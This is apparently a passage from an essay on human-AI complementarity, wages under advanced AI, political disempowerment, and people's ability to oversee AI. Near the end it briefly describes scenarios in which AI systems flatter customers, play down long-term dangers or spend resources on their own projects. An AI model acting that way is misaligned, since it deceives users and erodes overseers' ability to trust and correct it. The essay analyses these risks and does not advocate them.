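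The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If each error she catches would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduces, she can spoil about 4 per cent of the right answers, even with the better AI, before she does more harm than good. A hospital or an airline could sensibly keep a person for this reason long after she has stopped improving the average result.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of the rule and apply it to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. When radiologists read knee scans, their final answer was right in 203 of the 306 cases that the AI got wrong, a catch rate of 66 per cent, which is far better than in the example above. But they were also wrong in 249 of the 1,242 cases that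 the AI got right, or 20 per cent. To match the AI's accuracy, they needed to keep that share to about 16 per cent. Their final accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the AI alone.

In three of the seven studies, clinicians working with the AI were more accurate than either was alone. In all three, the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the most successful, orthopaedic surgeons looking for spinal fractures scored 79 per cent alone, the AI scored 78, and the surgeons scored 88 with its help. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team did worse than the AI alone. Seven studies are not many, and the AI's answers were simulated in all four studies where the team did worse.

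Campagner and colleagues call the pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest a different problem. In all four failures, clinicians kept their own wrong answers far more often than they gave up right ones to follow the AI, by 649 cases to 75 in one study of intestinal bleeding. Deferring more often would have raised the team's score, but someone who always defers can't improve on the AI's result.

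### The window for synergy

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what happens to a team as the AI improves and the person stays the same. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues, some of which they share. The person then combines the two estimates as if they were independent. A doctor might see a shadow on an X-ray, learn that the AI has also flagged it, and feel twice as sure, even though both were looking at the same shadow.

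Let H be the precision of the person's information, A that of the AI's, and P that of what everyone knew beforehand. (Precision is the inverse of the variance, so a higher number means a more reliable estimate.) Let r be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and let T = P + H + A. The expected squared error is

1/T + 2rA/T² for the person with the AI, and 1/(P + A) for the AI alone.

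The term with r is the penalty for overlap. A stronger AI helps the person, but it also does better alone, and because of the penalty, the AI alone eventually outperforms the two together. Setting P and H to 1, as Amin and colleagues do in their charts, gives the following windows.

| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | AI precision at which the team beats both (person = 1) |
|---|---|
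| 25% | Anything up to 2.6 |
| 45% | Anything up to 1.5 |
| 67% | Between 0.68 and 1.10 |
| 75% or more | None |

If the person and the AI share a quarter of their clues, she remains useful until the AI is about two and a half times as precise as she is. If they share two-thirds, a weak AI misleads her, and she stops being useful soon after the AI becomes more precise than she is. If they shared no clues, she would remain useful however precise the AI became.

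This result is theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real jobs to others. It also depends on the person misjudging which clues she shares with the AI. If she knew exactly, she would always improve on the AI's estimate, however good it became, as long as she had some information of her own. Better training or better-designed software could therefore let people improve on the AI for longer. But if the overlap is known, a program can also combine the two estimates, much as Shoresh's network chose between two chess players. The person would then still contribute information but no longer make the decision.

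### What people know that the AI doesn't

When avturchin reposted Gwern's comment, a reader replied that chess is a poor guide to the rest of life, because it offers limited options and both players can see everything. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess when the results suited them. That is a fair criticism of them, but the reader's objection stands. A chess engine has all the information about the position that its human partner has, whereas a doctor can notice things that an AI with only the scan and the blood tests would miss, such as that a patient is limping or seems afraid of her husband.

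Independent information can greatly improve a result even when neither partner performs well alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and each wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5 per cent chance of being ill. If both flag it using separate evidence, the chance is 83 per cent.

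How long this advantage lasts depends on what AI systems can observe. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap in a given field to stay stable as models improve, but only while the models draw on the same kinds of data. A camera in the consulting room would let the AI see the limp too. In other jobs, employers who record how their staff work are already closing the gap between what people and AI can observe.

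Chess also has fixed rules and an agreed goal, whereas a company choosing a new product must decide what counts as success. Experiments on teams mostly avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers or agreed scores. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the usual test of synergy can be applied only once the right answers are known. They also object that it leaves out fairness and how much of the person's time is used, and doesn't show whether the advantage will last after the AI is next updated. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2024 analysis excluded tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, and a partnership may be most useful on those tasks.

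These are good reasons not to assume that the experiments' results apply to all work. People usually know more than an AI does about what they want, and this may remain true even when the AI is much better at getting it for them. But this gives an airline's owners a more secure role than its mechanics, because the owners can tell the AI what they want from the airline, while the mechanics were hired for knowing how to keep the aircraft flying.

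## Wages and control when AI is better at most tasks

Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that someone who is worse than AI at everything could still have a well-paid job because of comparative advantage (Smith, 2024). He reasons that computing power will always be limited, so its owners will use it where it earns the most and leave other work to people.

In his example, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, or $2,000 doing electrical engineering. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Using the AI as a doctor would waste $1,000, so the human sees the patient even though the AI is five times better at it.

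The logic is sound, but it depends on a unit of computing power renting for $2,000. If companies build so many data centres that the rent falls to $50, the AI's appointment costs $50. Five of the human doctor's appointments are worth one of the AI's, so she can charge at most $10 for each.

### The wage ceiling

Suppose an AI system can do 100 analyses or 20 care visits in an hour, and a person can do one analysis or five visits. The AI gives up five analyses for each visit it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of one, so she has a comparative advantage in visits. If the AI rents for $400 an hour, each of its visits costs $20, and an hour of her visits is worth up to $100. If it rents for $8 an hour, each visit costs 40 cents and her hour is worth up to $2, even though her comparative advantage is the same.

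For any task that an AI can do as a substitute for a person,

wage ≤ (person's hourly output ÷ AI's hourly output) × price of an AI-hour.

Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people are useful, but not that they earn a living wage. The same ceiling limits what a worker can achieve by striking. If the care worker strikes, her employer can replace each hour of her work with fifteen minutes of AI time.

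Much depends on how the price of an AI-hour changes. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, an AI-hour that costs $400 would cost $8 in about 18 months. But the estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and an AI would also need a robot to make care visits.

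Smith argues that growing demand can counter falling prices. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, which raises the value of AI's best uses. But higher demand keeps the rent up only if suppliers can't add computing power in response. Smith points out that chip factories get more expensive with every generation, which slows suppliers but doesn't stop them.

Smith worries more about energy. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after the car arrived because people had better uses for the urban land and human effort that horses required. AI could likewise bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. When he reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, Smith stressed that he had said only that plentiful, well-paid work was possible, and he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy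 and land. Such laws would also support wages by keeping AI-hours expensive, but people's pay would then depend on political protection as well as on their usefulness.

### How far wages could fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change on the way to full automation. It divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. People gain at first, because machines speed up part of the work and make the human part more valuable.

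Wages can fall well before machines can do everything. In the model, labour is scarce only while

share of tasks that machines can do < K/(K + L),

where K is the stock of machines and L the number of workers, in units that make one machine equal to one worker at the tasks both can do. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, K is 4.6 and L is 1, so the threshold is 82 per cent. Beyond it, the remaining human-only tasks no longer keep everyone busy, and some people have to compete with machines. Workers in the basic model are interchangeable, so this competition sets everybody's wage. The parameters imply a wage of about 1.40 at the start and 0.50 past the threshold, which is what a machine earns.

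Investment in more machines raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too hard for machines, but if machines eventually master the hardest task people do, wages collapse however much people invest. In a simulation where machines master every task in 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In another, where a burst of automation is followed by slow progress, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

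Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. In his model, AI can do all work given enough computing power, and a person's wage cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replicate her work. But he proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always produce what they used to in a zone without AGI, so if a competitive market employs them elsewhere, their work must be worth at least as much there. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because computing power keeps growing and the human contribution does not.

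This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh mainly because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo's economy has no machines before AGI, so people in his zone would be working without them. In Korinek and Suh's model, people without machines would earn 0.50, the same as the wage after the collapse. In both models, people can earn at least what they could make without machines, but that may be far less than they earn today.

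Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that even this floor could give way, because people working without AI would still need land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if production needs other finite resources. Barnett writes output as

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where A is technology, L labour (human and AI), K capital and W land, and the exponents add up to 1. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by m while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of m⁻ᶜ. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion would halve wages, and a doubling of A would be enough to restore them.

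So this pressure is weak as long as technology improves quickly. Barnett thinks wages may well hold up for many years but expects them to fall eventually, because innovation has physical limits. Even 1 per cent productivity growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. AI systems that cost less to run than a person costs to feed would remove that limit. In January 2025 Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years, though these are guesses and not results of the model.

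Low wages need not mean poverty. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that most people will be much better off after full automation because they will have other income, such as returns on investments. That may be right, but premise 3 would no longer hold, because nobody would be paying these people for their contribution.

### Who gets the new tasks

Past automation created new tasks, and people did most of them. Korinek and Suh doubt that this protects people from AGI, because a new task usually combines old abilities in a new way. Writing prompts for AI, for example, requires people to decide what they want, write instructions, read the result and judge whether to try again. People could do all of this long before the job existed. An AI that already has the abilities a new job requires, and can combine them, could take the job as soon as it exists.

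This argument holds only if AI has all the component abilities. If it lacks one, new tasks that require that ability will go to people and may pay very well. But people need months or years to learn a new occupation, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has one that works. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs for people, and that it did so in the past because people were the bottleneck.

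### What might keep people needed

People are still the bottleneck in many jobs. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, while hospitals are short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, a radiologist checks the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is and signs the report. Some of the demand comes from an ageing population rather than from AI, but AI has not made radiologists redundant.

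Developers also have a reason to automate a bottleneck, because doing so lets the work it was delaying go ahead. Restrepo argues that if computing power keeps growing, firms will eventually automate all the work that growth depends on. People may keep what he calls supplementary work, which he suggests could include crafts, hospitality and design. The economy can grow without more of this work, and the price of the work does not rise much when it is scarce.

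This counts against premise 4, because people would keep the jobs that others could most easily do without, and those jobs would give them little bargaining power. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

Customers may also prefer a human for some work, such as teaching their children. The wage ceiling does not apply to this work, because AI cannot supply a human. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of it could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. But nobody knows how much of it there would be. As *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes, people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than before the car. Customers also need money to pay for this work, and if their own wages have collapsed, that money has to come from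 investments or the state.

Laws can reserve jobs for people even where customers don't care whether a person does them. Korinek and Suh calculate that if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, wages would keep growing exponentially, but the country would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had. Public sentiment can sustain a law that costs 2 per cent of output, but a law that costs nearly all of it would be much harder to defend, especially if neighbouring countries had no such law. Reserving only a few roles, such as judges and legislators, would cost far less but keep few people employed.

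### Whether governments look after people they don't need

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that if people owe their political power to being needed, they can expect to lose it when AI can do their work. They write that states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. Once AI produces the revenue, the first reason disappears. They compare this with states that get their revenue from oil and so gain little from educating their citizens.

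The argument's own evidence complicates it. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, slightly over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Neither ruler needed taxes from a productive population, but only Oman's built public services. Norway has also saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil.

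Drago and Laine attribute Norway's care for its citizens to a strong democracy that came before the oil. Following the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, they attribute Oman's to its ruler's fear of revolt, but they doubt that such fear would protect anyone from a state with AI surveillance and cheap drones. A reader's reply to *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, another of their examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. That is fair, but Norway and Oman still show that a government can look after people whose labour it does not need. People with political power before AGI may therefore be able to keep it, and they should worry most about losing the vote or the ability to resist.

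*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry to culture and to human control as a whole. Economies, cultures and states now respond to people partly because they cannot function without human participation. That dependence weakens as AI takes over work, decisions and companionship. The effects reinforce each other because economic power shapes politics and culture. People could permanently lose influence even if no AI system plans to take over.

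Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) that a lone individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him. Societies rarely unite like this, and he sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against people either. His point about individuals is a good one, since retired people keep their pensions and votes although no employer needs them. But *Gradual Disempowerment* does not require collusion, because data centres can outbid households for electricity without any agreement between their owners.

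Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a more damaging reply. Davidson argues that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the humans who own the capital, and governments can tax it. Presidents and heads of AI companies will still hold formal power, and if their AI systems are truthful, they will be warned before they lose it. He therefore expects a small group to end up with extreme power, unless the AI is misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

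Davidson also describes how he might be wrong. In this scenario, about twenty AI companies compete, and customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People decide that it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own projects. A minority still wants truthful AI, but its share of wealth shrinks. This seems less likely than a small group keeping power, but it could result from ordinary customer choices without anyone intending harm.

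Either outcome would leave most people without power. But Davidson's small group would keep its power through property and office, even though nobody needed its labour. Medieval lords needed their serfs but gave them almost no say. Being needed is one of several sources of power, so premise 4 holds in only some societies.

### A job, a veto and the ability to check

Even a person with real bargaining power may lack the control over AI that premise 5 requires. Having a role could mean being paid, having a formal right to approve what AI does, or being able to judge and correct it, and a person can have any one of these without the others.

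The care worker who earns $100 an hour has a job because AI-hours are expensive. But she has no say in what the AI does with the time she frees up, and she can't tell whether it does that work well.

People don't need to earn a wage to have formal political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI even if AI systems come to control much of the economy. However, if an AI drafted a 2,000-page tax code and the government put it to a referendum, voters could reject it, but few would know whether they should.

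Suppose a retired engineer's old password still works on the electricity grid's control system. Nobody pays her, and she has no right to use the controls, but she notices that the AI running the grid is about to overload a line, and she knows how to stop it.

Control requires the authority to intervene and the ability to know when to do so. Davidson thinks people in charge could rely on truthful AI advisers to tell them when to intervene, much as shareholders rely on auditors. This could work, but shareholders who suspect an auditor can hire a second one or go to court, and both options depend on other people being able to read the accounts. Likewise, somebody would have to be able to tell whether the AI advisers were truthful.

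Bargaining power can help people stay in control of AI. A union whose members an employer cannot replace could demand outside inspectors, access to records and time to test a system before it goes into use. But bargaining cannot secure inspection methods that nobody has invented.
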